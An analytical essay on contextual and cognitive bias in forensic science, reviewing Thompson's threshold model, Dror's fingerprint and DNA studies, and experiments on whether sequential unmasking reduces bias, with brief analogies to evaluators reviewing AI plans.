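Context can make an examiner right more often and still weaken the evidence, which Thompson calls the "criminalist's paradox". *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) gives an exact test of relevance that helps explain why. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints. Information is task-relevant if it changes the probability of E given that the prints have the same source, or the probability of E given that they have different sources.

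A confession doesn't affect how similar the two fingerprints should look, whether the suspect or someone else left the mark. By contrast, suppose the police seized a suspect's shoe six months after someone left a shoeprint at the scene. The delay is relevant because six months of wear could make the shoe look different even if it did leave the print. In a fingerprint case, the suspect's own print is one of the two things the examiner must compare, so a laboratory can delay showing it to the examiner but can't withhold it.

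Some forensic scientists object that doctors consider a patient's whole history, so examiners should consider the whole case. Thompson replies that a doctor makes the final diagnosis, whereas a forensic examiner supplies one input to a decision that belongs to the judge or jury. An examiner is more like a technician who reads a scan. In AI plan review, an evaluator who alone decides whether a plan goes ahead resembles the doctor and has to weigh the rationale at some point. If the evaluator instead passes a verdict to a person who also reads the rationale, that person may count the rationale twice by treating it and the verdict as separate support.

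### Moving the threshold for a match

Most American examiners of fingerprints and similar patterns report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, rather than a number like 40. Learning of a confession would therefore bias them by making them more willing to declare an identification.

Thompson (2023) models this using data from a large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. Pairs of prints from the same finger usually look more similar than pairs from different fingers, but the two groups overlap. The examiner declares an identification when the similarity passes a threshold. In the study, the threshold was about 2.97 standard deviations above the average for different fingers, and an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 would cut the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2 would cut it to 38.7. The ratio falls this fast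 because false identifications are very rare at first, so a small absolute increase multiplies them several times, while correct identifications are already common and can't rise much.

Thompson then put these examiners into a simple imaginary legal system in which the verdict depends on one eyewitness and one forensic report. When the identification threshold dropped from 3 to 2, and the exclusion threshold dropped by the same amount, convictions of guilty suspects rose from 62.4% to 74.4% and convictions of innocent suspects from 1.6% to 6.3%.

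Whether the lower threshold is worse overall depends on what share of suspects are guilty. Thompson scored a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. With that scoring, the highest thresholds he tried gave the best results when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest did when 90% were. So an examiner who relaxed the threshold when the other evidence was strong could, in principle, improve the system's results by this measure. This is probably the best case for letting examiners use context.

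Thompson answers that examiners hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. Thompson also argues that judging the whole case is not the examiner's job, and that a lower threshold puts innocent suspects at greater risk. The argument about risk depends on values, because someone who cares only about the total score would accept the extra risk. The point about slanted information is stronger, because it holds even for someone who accepts Thompson's scoring.

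The economic analysis by Glen Whitman and Roger Koppl, another signatory of the 2008 letter, helps explain why the threshold would move. According to the abstract in Reason's *Rational Bias in Forensics*, examiners' conclusions depend partly on their prior beliefs about the suspect's guilt and on how much they care about convicting the guilty compared with the innocent. For instance, an examiner who considers a false match ten times as bad as a missed one should declare a match once the odds of a true match pass 10:1. If the examiner starts from even odds, the mark must have a likelihood ratio above 10. But an examiner who assumes that the police usually have the right person, and starts at 5:1, needs a likelihood ratio only just above 2.

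This examiner read the mark correctly and made no error of logic. Sequencing alone wouldn't change the final judgement, because the examiner would record that the mark was weak and then declare a match anyway. The court would be better off if the examiner reported how strong the mark was and left others to decide whether it matched.

### Order effects and the ideal Bayesian

The argument from order effects is broader than the one about circular reasoning. Under this argument, early information of any kind, including a colleague's theory, affects how people interpret what comes later. Dror illustrates this with a row of three symbols, the middle of which could be either a B or a 13. People who start from the left see A, B, 14, and people who start from the right often see 14, 13, A.

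Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) connect forensic bias to classic psychological research on expectations and on primacy, the tendency for what comes first to have more influence. An earlier review by Saks, Risinger and colleagues, *Context effects in forensic science*, drew on fields as different as astronomy and medicine and described the influence of context as "small but relentless". The psychology is well supported, but it doesn't imply that the effect is large in any particular case.

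According to *Do Observer Effects Matter?* (Koppl, Charlton and colleagues, 2015), the size of the effect depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, what the analyst expects and what the analyst wants. Some analysts do want a particular answer. Thompson quotes a DNA analyst's laboratory note from Virginia that reads "Need this case to put S. away", where S. is the suspect.

The order of the evidence would not affect an ideal Bayesian's conclusion. In the odds example, 1 × 4 × 10 and 1 × 10 × 4 both come to 40. This remains true when the pieces of evidence are connected. If the suspect confessed only after the police mentioned the mark, the two together might multiply the odds by 15 instead of 40. Someone who considers the mark first multiplies by 10 and then by only 1.5, because the confession adds little once the mark is known. Someone who considers the confession first multiplies by 4 and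 then by 3.75, which also gives 15.

If examiners reasoned like this, sequencing would not improve their conclusions. It can help only in two ways. First, it may change how the examiner interprets ambiguous evidence, so that a mark worth 10 does not seem to be worth 40. Second, it may produce an initial record that someone else uses. If an examiner records 10, hears about the confession and then reports 40, a court that sees both figures can use the 10.

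It can be rational to read the middle symbol as a B because it follows an A, since context is often a good guide to an unclear shape. The mistake is to forget that the reading came from context and later offer the B as independent evidence that the row consists of letters. Recording a first reading before the examiner sees the context guards against this by preserving what the examiner could see without it. If the theory is right, most of the benefit should come in cases where the evidence is ambiguous, such as smudged marks and DNA mixtures.

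### The risk of early commitment

If first impressions strongly influence later judgments, an examiner's first impression of the smudge should too. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner forms a view from the poorest evidence in the case and writes it down before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who has misread the smudge may then defend the mistake instead of using the print to correct it.

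Dror accepts part of this, writing that any hypothesis can lead people to look for confirmation and dismiss what conflicts with it. He still thinks examiners do much better to form their own hypothesis from the evidence and then compare it with other people's than to start from someone else's. He also recommends keeping several hypotheses open, as doctors do when more than one illness could explain the symptoms.

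Another reply is that stubbornness about a first record should mostly lead to missed matches and seldom to false ones. A misreading made before seeing the suspect's print will rarely happen to reproduce that person's details, whereas one made afterwards is likely to favour a match. In the earlier swab example, an analyst who wrongly ruled out dropout at location B and refused to reconsider would exclude the man who had left the DNA. A legal system that treats false convictions as much worse than false acquittals might accept more missed matches in exchange for fewer false ones.

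But the reply is incomplete. Wrongly excluding the real culprit can leave an innocent person under suspicion. A first reading can also be too vague and so fit too many people. The trade-off also looks different outside criminal law. An evaluator who hastily condemns an AI system's good plan, and then won't listen to the rationale, blocks that plan, and there may be no strong reason to prefer this error to approving a bad one.

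The limits on revision in linear sequential unmasking can block corrections as well as biased changes. Suppose examiners want to change 100 judgements after seeing the suspect's print, and 60 of the changes would correct real oversights while 40 would come from bias. A ban on revision would prevent all 100. Whether the ban does more good than harm depends on the proportion of each kind of change and on how serious each kind of mistake is, and theory alone can't determine either. The confidence ratings help with doubtful judgements, but not when an examiner was confident and wrong.

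### The 2009 dispute over acting before the evidence was in

Legal scholars had been pressing courts on this subject for some years. *The Daubert/Kumho Implications of Observer Effects in Forensic Science* (Risinger, Saks and colleagues, 2002) connected the psychology of expectation to the US Supreme Court's rulings on when judges should admit expert testimony. The 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, built on that work. Its critics mostly accepted that bias was possible, but disputed whether laboratories should change their procedures before anyone had measured the bias.

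In his 2009 reply, Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how common the bias was. He noted that hardly anyone had systematically surveyed analysts' subjective decisions, and hoped that "compelling theory" would not distract people from the need for data. Krane and colleagues refused to treat DNA analysts as immune, pointing out that such bias, which they called observer effects, appears in many other settings. They also quoted the forensic scientist Peter Gill, who had said that ten colleagues shown the same DNA mixture would probably give ten different answers. Gill's remark is good evidence that mixtures are ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the answers lean toward the suspect.

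Brent Ostrum, a senior document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, raised a further objection later that year. He reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited, several of which had tested students, and found them inconclusive about qualified examiners. He supported more research but opposed fixing a problem before anyone understood it, because the fix might cause problems "worse than the original concern".

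Krane and colleagues defended the studies and compared observer effects to colour blindness, which experience as a pilot or painter cannot cure. They added that if experience did cure bias, every examiner would still give unreliable testimony early on, which would itself be a reason to adopt sequential unmasking. They called the worry about unforeseen harm vague and pointed out that some laboratories already used the procedure. They also claimed that it had "virtually no cost". Finally, they argued that because a guilty verdict requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, those who deny the importance of bias should have to prove its absence.

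Others shared their impatience. In slides published by the National Academies, one speaker said that if limited to a single reform, they would choose blind testing in everyday practice over research to measure error rates. Thompson describes a colleague who studies finches and considers blind DNA testing essential for determining which males fathered which chicks. He asks why forensic laboratories should be less careful when their results can send someone to prison.

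These are strong arguments that bias is a real risk, and they justify hiding confessions and criminal records from analysts who don't need them. They are weaker arguments for sequencing. Neither reply really answers Wells's point that a laboratory could adopt the procedure and never learn whether it had helped. The standard of proof is a good reason to make prosecutors show that their evidence is sound, but it doesn't show that sequencing improves that evidence either.

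The claim about cost was also too hasty. Thompson's 2011 description makes it more plausible, since he thought an analyst could follow the procedure with little extra effort and without a separate case manager. But the 2008 protocol included a case manager, whose time costs money. Early commitment is another possible drawback, and it makes Ostrum's vague worry more specific.

Whether sequencing is worth even a modest amount of extra time depends on how well it works. Suppose that bias would change one conclusion in every 100, that sequencing prevents half of those changes, and that it adds half an hour to each comparison. A laboratory would then spend 100 hours for each biased conclusion it prevented, which seems worthwhile if the alternative is a wrongful conviction. If sequencing prevented none of those changes, the laboratory would get only a better record of how its examiners reached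 their conclusions for the same 100 hours.

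## Experiments on whether context changes examiners' conclusions

In an experiment on contextual bias, researchers give people the same evidence with different background information and compare their conclusions. Ideally, the participants are working examiners who don't know they are being tested, and the researchers assign the background information at random and know the correct answer. Hardly any experiments in this field meet all these conditions. Those with real examiners are often very small or lack a proper comparison group, and many of the larger ones tested students or members of the public.

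### Handwriting

In 1984 L. S. Miller gave three forged cheques to twelve people trained in handwriting examination. Six received one suspect's handwriting, along with potentially biasing information about the case. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no such information. None of the suspects had written the signatures. In the first group, four people wrongly concluded that the suspect had written them, one was undecided, and one correctly eliminated him. In the second group, all six eliminated all three suspects.

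This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of the twelve got the right answer, and if those seven had been split between the groups at random, the first group would have had just one of them about once in 130 tries. But the groups differed in the number of suspects as well as in the case information. An examiner with three suspects' handwriting has less reason to expect any particular one to match, which is the idea behind the evidence line-up. Miller's result may therefore owe as much to the number of suspects as to the case information.

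Brent Ostrum, the Canadian document examiner, dismissed the study because Miller had called the participants college students. Krane and colleagues replied, in the exchange collected in *Sequential Unmasking*, that all twelve had finished their training and that four were court-qualified examiners working for police agencies. Two of those four were in the first group. One made the false identification, and the other was undecided, explaining that the suspect's known handwriting showed signs of disguise. That explanation illustrates how expectation can lead an examiner to attribute a difference to disguise when it ought to count against a match.

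Thirty years later Jeff Kukucka and Saul Kassin tested the effect of a confession on its own. They asked 169 people to read about a bank robbery and compare the robber's handwriting with the suspect's. In one version the suspect had confessed and later retracted it, and in the other he had denied guilt. The samples came from different people, so any match was a mistake. The confession tripled the odds of a match. (If 10% of people would have declared a match anyway, tripling the odds brings that to 25%.)

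The confession had less effect on how similar the handwriting looked. The two groups' ratings on a ten-point scale differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). Perhaps the confession mostly made people readier to say "match", as in Thompson's model of a shifting threshold, and did little to change what they saw. The participants were laypeople, and trained examiners might have behaved differently.

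### Fingerprints

The best-known experiments tested eleven fingerprint experts in total. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2005) tested the first five, who had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year but didn't know when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in 2000. A colleague then presented the pair as the one that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case, and asked for an opinion. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

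Of the five experts, one called the prints a match again, three called them a definite non-match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide. Two outside examiners who knew nothing about the study had confirmed all five matches, so the original answers were probably right, although nobody knew for certain.

Four of the five experts changed their minds, but with so few experts the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues argued that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the extra ones had changed their minds, roughly 10% of the total would still have done so. (The exact figure is 4 in 50, or 8%.) But experts sometimes change their minds without any prompting, and the study had no control group, so there is no way to tell whether 8% is more than usual.

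The follow-up study, Dror and Charlton's *Why experts make errors* (2006), gave six experts eight pairs of fingerprints each, again from their own old cases. Half the pairs came without background information, and the experts changed their conclusions on 8% of these. The other half came with an everyday detail that went against the expert's earlier conclusion, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

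| Expert's earlier conclusion | Background | Pairs | Conclusions changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggested an exclusion | 12 | 4 |
| Exclusion | None | 12 | 1 |
| Exclusion | Suggested a match | 12 | 0 |

In this study, the experts changed 4 of 24 past conclusions when given the biasing background and 2 of 24 without it. If the background had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still have occurred by chance about a third of the time. One expert made three of the six changes. People usually summarise the study by saying that the experts changed 5 of 24 past matches and 1 of 24 past exclusions, but this is a less fair comparison because those totals mix pairs with and without the background.

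The breakdown also weakens Krane and colleagues' argument in the 2009 dispute that the study implied a false-positive rate of at least 1 in 48, high enough to justify preventive action. They were replying to Ostrum, who had pointed out that the experts moved mostly toward exclusion, which is not how innocent people get convicted. The expert who switched from an exclusion to a match did so on a pair with no biasing background information, and all twelve attempts to push an expert from an exclusion to a match failed.

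Krane and colleagues also had two better replies. One was that a false exclusion can let a guilty person go free. The other drew on a study of four crime laboratories in which, on average, more than 90% of results linked the suspect to the scene or the victim. Examiners in ordinary casework therefore presumably feel more pressure toward a match than away from one, but this finding does not show how often they give in to that pressure.

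There is stronger evidence that database software can nudge examiners toward a false match. In 2012 Dror and colleagues ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before passing them to examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report that the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The top result is usually the software's best candidate, so the examiners had some reason to favour it, but the order of the list still caused them to make mistakes.

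Other experiments found no effect of context. In 2007 Schiffer and Champod had 48 forensic science students mark the features they could see in fingermarks. The researchers varied the case information and whether the students had the known print. Neither changed the number of features the students reported on any of the marks.

This result counts against the theory of circular reasoning but doesn't refute it, because a student could report twelve features either way and still move a few of them to suit the suspect's print. In a later experiment, Schiffer found that case pressure and the known print together did influence how people evaluated the finished comparison, though only on some marks. If that pattern is general, context mostly biases the final judgement, and the first record was already fairly safe from it.

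Krane and colleagues had cited the 2007 study as one of several that confirmed observer effects in forensic work. They also cited a 1989 study by Beckham and colleagues, in which 180 mental health experts assessed insanity pleas. Neither study found a statistically significant bias, so Ostrum was right to object to both citations.

*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant null result. Fingerprint examiners and students received varying amounts of case information and compared fingerprints and shoeprints, some matching and some not. Neither hiding the case information nor removing only the irrelevant parts detectably changed their conclusions. The background may have been too mild or the prints too easy, but the result still counts against the idea that any irrelevant detail will noticeably sway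 an examiner.

### The Georgia DNA mixture

The 2008 protocol was designed for DNA laboratories, but the first published experiment on bias in interpreting DNA came three years later. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used data from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in exchange for a lighter sentence, and state law required corroboration of his testimony. The original analysts reported that they could not exclude one of the men he named, Kerry Robinson, as a contributor to the DNA mixture.

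Dror and Hampikian gave the same data and technical details to 17 analysts at a single government laboratory without telling them the context of the case. Twelve excluded Robinson, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed that he could not be excluded.

Seventeen colleagues following the same guidelines gave three different answers, which is strong evidence that reading a DNA mixture is subjective. Dror and Hampikian also cite surveys by John Butler of NIST, the US standards institute, in which laboratories used identical data to calculate how rare a matching profile would be. Their answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in a quadrillion.

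The study is much weaker evidence of bias, because no one randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea bargain. It compares the conclusions of 17 analysts in one laboratory with the conclusion that other analysts reached in a single case, and the two groups may have differed in training or in their rules for reading mixtures. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without hearing about the plea bargain.

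The choice of case makes it even harder to tell whether context caused the disagreement. Boise State University's *Hampikian's forensic work assists in exoneration of innocent man* (2022) quotes Greg Hampikian as saying he suggested the case to Dror as "a real-life example of how bias operates when data is murky". If researchers pick a case because the conclusion looks wrong, new analysts will probably disagree with that conclusion, whatever caused the mistake. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

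The conclusion seems to have been wrong. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, four profiles from Hampikian's laboratory each shared at least as many alleles with the mixture as Robinson's did. The closest was that of a 22-year-old white woman. The 2011 study did not persuade the judge who reviewed the case. News4Jax's *DNA analysis clears Georgia man who served 17 years* (2020) reports that another court ruling vacated the conviction in January 2020, after a new DNA analysis. By then Robinson had served 17 years.

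The 17 analysts worked without the case story, but they received the suspects' profiles together with the mixture, which is not the order that sequential unmasking requires. Twelve of them still excluded Robinson. If anything, the study supports hiding the story, and it provides little evidence about when to reveal the suspect's profile.

### Child deaths and the caretaker

*Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, a 2021 paper by Dror, Judy Melinek and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 133 forensic pathologists decided whether a young child's death was an accident or a homicide. All of them received the same medical findings, but in one version the child was Black and the caretaker was the mother's boyfriend, and in the other the child was white and the caretaker was the grandmother. The pathologists leaned more toward homicide in the first version. Forensic pathologists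 argued that they needed the non-medical information in this experiment, whereas few people would argue that a fingerprint examiner needs to hear about a confession.

The two details changed together, so the result can't show whether race or the caretaker was responsible. Testing all four combinations would have separated their effects. The case was also invented, so there was no true answer to compare the rulings with.

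Members of the profession objected that the caretaker's identity is relevant medical information, part of the history any pathologist would want. Dror accepts that a pathologist may have seen more homicides among children left with a mother's boyfriend than among those left with relatives. He calls relying on that experience base-rate bias, because the ruling can then depend on who was looking after the child even when the medical evidence is identical.

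An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose the injuries are three times as likely after an assault as after a fall, and the odds of an assault before the examination are 1:6 if the grandmother was there and 1:1 if the boyfriend was. The injuries then raise the probability of assault to 33% in the first case and 75% in the second. Two pathologists could therefore rule differently on the same injuries without either reasoning badly.

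But the caretaker's identity doesn't change how likely those injuries are after an assault or after a fall, so by Thompson's test it is irrelevant to interpreting them. The dispute is therefore largely about what a pathologist's job is. A pathologist who has to rule on whether a death was a homicide must decide what happened, and so has good reason to use everything they know. If the pathologist instead reported how strongly the injuries pointed to an assault, the court could consider the caretaker's identity separately.

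One weakness of the objection is that pathologists' sense of how often boyfriends kill children comes partly from earlier rulings. If they call a death a homicide more readily when a boyfriend was present, the records will contain more homicides by boyfriends, which will seem to justify the next such ruling. Dror makes this argument about race, noting that death certificates list homicide more often for Black children than for white ones. The point about medical history doesn't obviously justify using the child's race.

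### Faces and software scores

Two experiments from 2025 asked members of the public to compare faces. This is less artificial than asking them to compare fingerprints, because untrained people do compare faces in practice. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 facial recognition searches.

Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a surveillance image of a criminal and three candidates whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the criminal on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 4.21 for the candidate with the top score, 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest. However, the scores had no effect on whom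 participants picked. Of the 110 people who chose someone, about a third chose each candidate.

The second task replaced the scores with biographical details, also assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the details affected the similarity ratings only slightly but affected the choices a lot. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 43 picked the man with the convictions, 22 the man who had been in prison, and 19 the Coast Guard veteran.

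The scores changed how similar the faces looked without changing the decisions, and the criminal record did roughly the reverse. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may bias people more than a number does. They also point out that the faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, and most participants were white, so the second task may have been harder.

Another explanation is that participants were asked which candidate had committed the crime. A record of similar crimes is some evidence of that, even though it doesn't help identify the face in the picture, so some of the 43 may have answered sensibly. The choices of the 22 who picked a man who was in prison at the time are harder to justify. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the mention of prison but missed the dates. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors when tested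 on what they had read.

All the candidates were innocent, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the extra information ever helps. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) did include true matches. Its 195 participants watched short videos of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph, and judged whether both showed the same person. Before each photograph, they read either the verdict of a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional ability to recognise faces, or a note that no super-recogniser had seen the video. The verdicts were fictional and were right half the time.

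| Super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Correct answers when it was the same person | Correct answers when it was a different person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 84% | 76% |
| None given | 82% | 79% |
| No match | 76% | 83% |

Correct verdicts tended to improve accuracy, and incorrect ones tended to reduce it. A false "no match" verdict clearly reduced correct answers, from 82% with no verdict to 76%. A false "match" verdict reduced them from 79% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. The 2006 fingerprint experts were also easier to persuade to drop a match than to declare one, but the two experiments are too different for this similarity to mean much.

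*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the claim that context makes decisions more accurate as a "persistent counterargument" to withholding it. The table shows that outside information improves accuracy when it is right. Its value therefore depends on how often it is right, and in this experiment that was no more often than chance. A real super-recogniser would presumably do better, but the problem of double counting would remain.

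### Clear and ambiguous evidence

Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In a 2005 study by Dror, Charlton and two co-authors, 27 students compared 96 pairs of fingerprints. On ambiguous pairs, the students declared a match 47% of the time with no story and 58% of the time after reading about violent crimes and seeing disturbing photographs. This rose to 66% when the screen also briefly flashed the words "guilty" and "same". The stories had no significant effect on clear pairs.

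The students always saw the neutral pairs first and the most emotional ones last, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. But those would probably have affected the clear pairs too. In the second fingerprint study, five of the six changed conclusions involved difficult pairs, though examiners were given no biasing background for two of those five. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar findings for distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts.

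Curley and colleagues' result is a partial exception. The fictional verdicts influenced people somewhat more when the video was poor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The poor video may not have been poor enough, since it reduced average accuracy only from 82% to 78%.

If context changes examiners' conclusions mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, the effect measured in an experiment on hard cases is a poor guide to the effect in ordinary casework. In a laboratory where one comparison in ten is difficult, context might have a large effect on those comparisons and almost none on the rest. The laboratory could then save effort by using its strictest precautions only for the difficult ones.

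### Small samples and inexperienced participants

The 2019 systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which Curley and colleagues quote, reported that "29 studies in 14 disciplines" demonstrated an influence of confirmation bias. That range of disciplines makes it hard to believe that forensic science is immune. But a count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and journals may be less inclined to publish studies that find no effect. Two of the Curley paper's authors called in 2020 for more rigorous and realistic research.

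These experiments often test far too few experts to establish the size of the effect. Suppose biasing information raises the rate of changed conclusions from 8% to 17%, as the second fingerprint study suggests. Researchers would need about 240 comparisons with the information and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, but Dror and Charlton had 24 of each.

Students and laypeople are easier to recruit, but it is unclear how well they stand in for examiners. Stewart and Kukucka see little reason to think that training protects anyone from bias. They cite an experiment at a mock crime scene in which biasing information affected experienced investigators and undergraduates equally. Pena and colleagues urge caution about using students. The fingerprint examiners in their study outperformed students on fingerprints but not on shoeprints, so even examiners may be the wrong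 participants when working outside their speciality.

A highly skilled examiner could still be easily biased, but skill can reduce the opportunity for bias. If a mark that is unclear to a student is clear to an expert, the expert has less need of hints, and an experiment on students will overstate the risk of bias among experts.

### From a bias to a remedy

If later experiments confirm that context has a large effect on real examiners, that would be a good reason to stop telling them about confessions. But it wouldn't show that any particular safeguard works in practice, since case managers can leak information and examiners can guess what they haven't heard. Pena and colleagues directly tested removing the information and found no benefit.

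These experiments alone don't show that sequencing works. Most of them compared people who had a piece of information with people who never got it, so at best they measure what permanent blinding could achieve. Sequencing only delays the information, so an examiner giving a final judgement knows everything the biased participants knew.

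## Experiments on whether sequencing reduces bias

A test of whether sequencing reduces bias needs three groups of people who judge the same case. One group never gets the biasing information, one gets it at the start, and one gets it only after recording a first judgement. The difference between the first two groups' judgements measures the bias. If sequencing works, the third group's final judgements should be close to the first group's.

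Only two published experiments seem to have used this full design. Both were preregistered (the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data), and both come from forensic psychology, where the evidence is a case file or a victim's statement rather than a fingerprint. Sequencing did not protect the final judgement from bias in either experiment.

### The risk scale experiment

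In *Bias is persistent*, Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere described a fictional man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague, and asked 308 people to assess his risk of reoffending. Most had never assessed anyone's risk, so they first watched an 88-second video and took a short quiz. They then scored the man on four items from the BARR-2002R, a standard scale that predicts reoffending from an offender's age at release and criminal record.

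Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. The researchers chose these details to make him seem dangerous, and randomly assigned each person to see them before scoring, after scoring or never. After the scoring, everyone learned the correct result, which was a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of a violent or sexual offence within five years. Participants then said whether their own assessment of his risk was higher than the scale's, lower or the same.

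| When people saw the irrelevant details | People | Scored the scale incorrectly | Final assessment departed from the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 106 | 19% | 48% |
| Before scoring | 99 | 32% | 76% |
| After scoring | 103 | 23% | 72% |

The irrelevant details raised the share of people who departed from the scale by 28 percentage points, and showing the details late reduced that share by only 4 points. This small improvement disappears when the score reflects the size of the departures. The researchers gave 1 point for agreeing with the scale, 2 for departing from it and 3 for departing strongly. The average was 1.58 for people who never saw the details, 1.82 for those who saw them early and 1.85 for those who saw them late. Slightly fewer people departed from the scale when the details came late, but more of them departed strongly.

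The bias was 0.40 standard deviations, which is small to moderate, so the groups overlapped a lot. In men's height, that would be a difference of a little under 3 centimetres.

The researchers reported the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios in the theoretical arguments above. The data were about 21.5 times as probable if the irrelevant details caused bias as if they didn't, but about 7.5 times as probable if sequencing made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

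The Bayes factor of 7.5 probably overstates the case against sequencing. To calculate it, the researchers had to specify how large the benefit would be if sequencing worked. They used a common default, which puts about two thirds of its weight on benefits larger than 0.40 standard deviations. But the whole bias was only about that size, so even a perfect safeguard could hardly have produced a larger benefit. Assuming smaller benefits would have given a smaller Bayes factor. The Bayes factor also fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded the 76 people who had scored the scale incorrectly.

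By a rough calculation from the published averages, people who saw the details late scored 0.03 points higher than those who saw them early, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.16. Sequencing could therefore have lowered the average by up to 0.13 points, about half of the 0.24-point bias, but it is very unlikely to have removed all of it. Detecting a halving reliably would take 300 to 400 people in each group, and this experiment had about 100.

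Oberlader and Verschuere think statistical power matters little here, because the two averages were nearly identical and a difference that small would have no practical value. They are right about the difference they observed, but the true difference could be larger.

### Departure from the scale and accuracy

The experiment measured how often participants departed from the scale. It could not measure how often they were wrong, because the offender was fictional. A participant who raised the risk from 12% to 15% and one who raised it to 60% could both count as having gone above the scale.

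Departure from the scale is still a reasonable stand-in for error, because scales like this one generally predict reoffending better than unaided judgement does. *Bias is persistent* also cites studies in which professionals overrode such scales, almost always upward, and predicted worse as a result. But almost half the people who never saw the irrelevant details departed from the scale too, often because they already believed that sex offenders in general reoffend more than it implies, and neither sequencing nor blinding can do much about that belief.

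The participants' explanations suggest why the timing mattered so little. In each of the two groups that saw the irrelevant details, 70 people gave a reason for going above the scale. Of these, 56 cited the details in the group that saw them early, and 53 in the group that saw them late. They apparently treated the man's lack of empathy as evidence that he was dangerous. Someone who sees it that way will raise their estimate whether they learn about it early or late, just as the order of the evidence doesn't affect an ideal Bayesian's conclusion.

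The theory also predicts that sequencing will help most when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a smudged fingermark. An offender's age and number of convictions leave little room for interpretation, so this was a rather unfavourable test of sequencing.

Sequencing may have protected the first record. People who saw the irrelevant details before scoring the scale made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw them afterward or never saw them. It is fair to combine the latter two groups because they had the same information when they scored the scale. If the details had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 30 tries.

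This comparison wasn't preregistered, so it is weak evidence. People with more to read may also have made mistakes because they lost track of the facts they needed, not because they were biased. Sequencing would still help in that case, but only by reducing distraction.

### The 2025 exchange of commentaries

Jeff Kukucka, who helped create LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), and Quigley-McBride, lead author of its worksheet, published a critical commentary in the same journal. They warned that the experiment could make LSU-E look less effective than it is. Both had an interest in defending the method, but their objections deserve an answer on their merits. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

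One objection was that LSU-E would never have shown participants the irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that leaving such details out is rarely possible in forensic psychology, where there is little guidance on what counts as relevant. German law, for instance, requires experts to assess each offender's individual circumstances, so they have to read much more than a risk scale uses.

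The objection describes LSU-E correctly. A laboratory that can hide a confession from a fingerprint examiner should do so, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise. But irrelevant information allows a cleaner test of whether recording a judgement first protects people from what they learn later, because any systematic change in the final judgement is then bias. Relevant information ought to change the final judgement, so researchers would have to separate justified changes from biased ones.

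Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that participants learned the correct score, which real experts never do. Oberlader and Verschuere agreed that this made the experiment less realistic. They had done it because the participants were untrained, and they wanted everyone to start from the same score.

Telling participants the score could have affected the results in two opposite ways. It gave the first record unusual authority, and if people abandon even an official score, they may be readier still to abandon their own reading of a smudge. But it also corrected any scoring mistakes caused by early exposure to the details, which removed one of the main ways that sequencing could have helped. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate first record didn't protect people from later information, but it can't show how much a biased one would have affected their final assessment.

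The experiment has a related weakness that the reply doesn't discuss. Participants answered a few multiple-choice items and then received the scale's result for the offender, without ever writing down their own view of how dangerous he was. An examiner who marks up a fingerprint and signs the record has committed to a personal judgement, and may be more reluctant to abandon it. That reluctance could protect against bias or entrench a mistake, and this experiment can't show much about either.

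The third objection was that the design couldn't show how people's thinking changed as they received the information. Oberlader and Verschuere accepted this. Each person gave only one final assessment, so the researchers could compare groups but couldn't track how any one person's judgment changed. They suggested asking future participants to think aloud as they work.

Oberlader and Verschuere themselves pointed out that they had not tested experts. In the original paper, they said they didn't expect experts to behave differently, because everyone shares the causes of bias. Research on professionals who override risk scales gives this some support. In their reply, they still called for experiments with experts.

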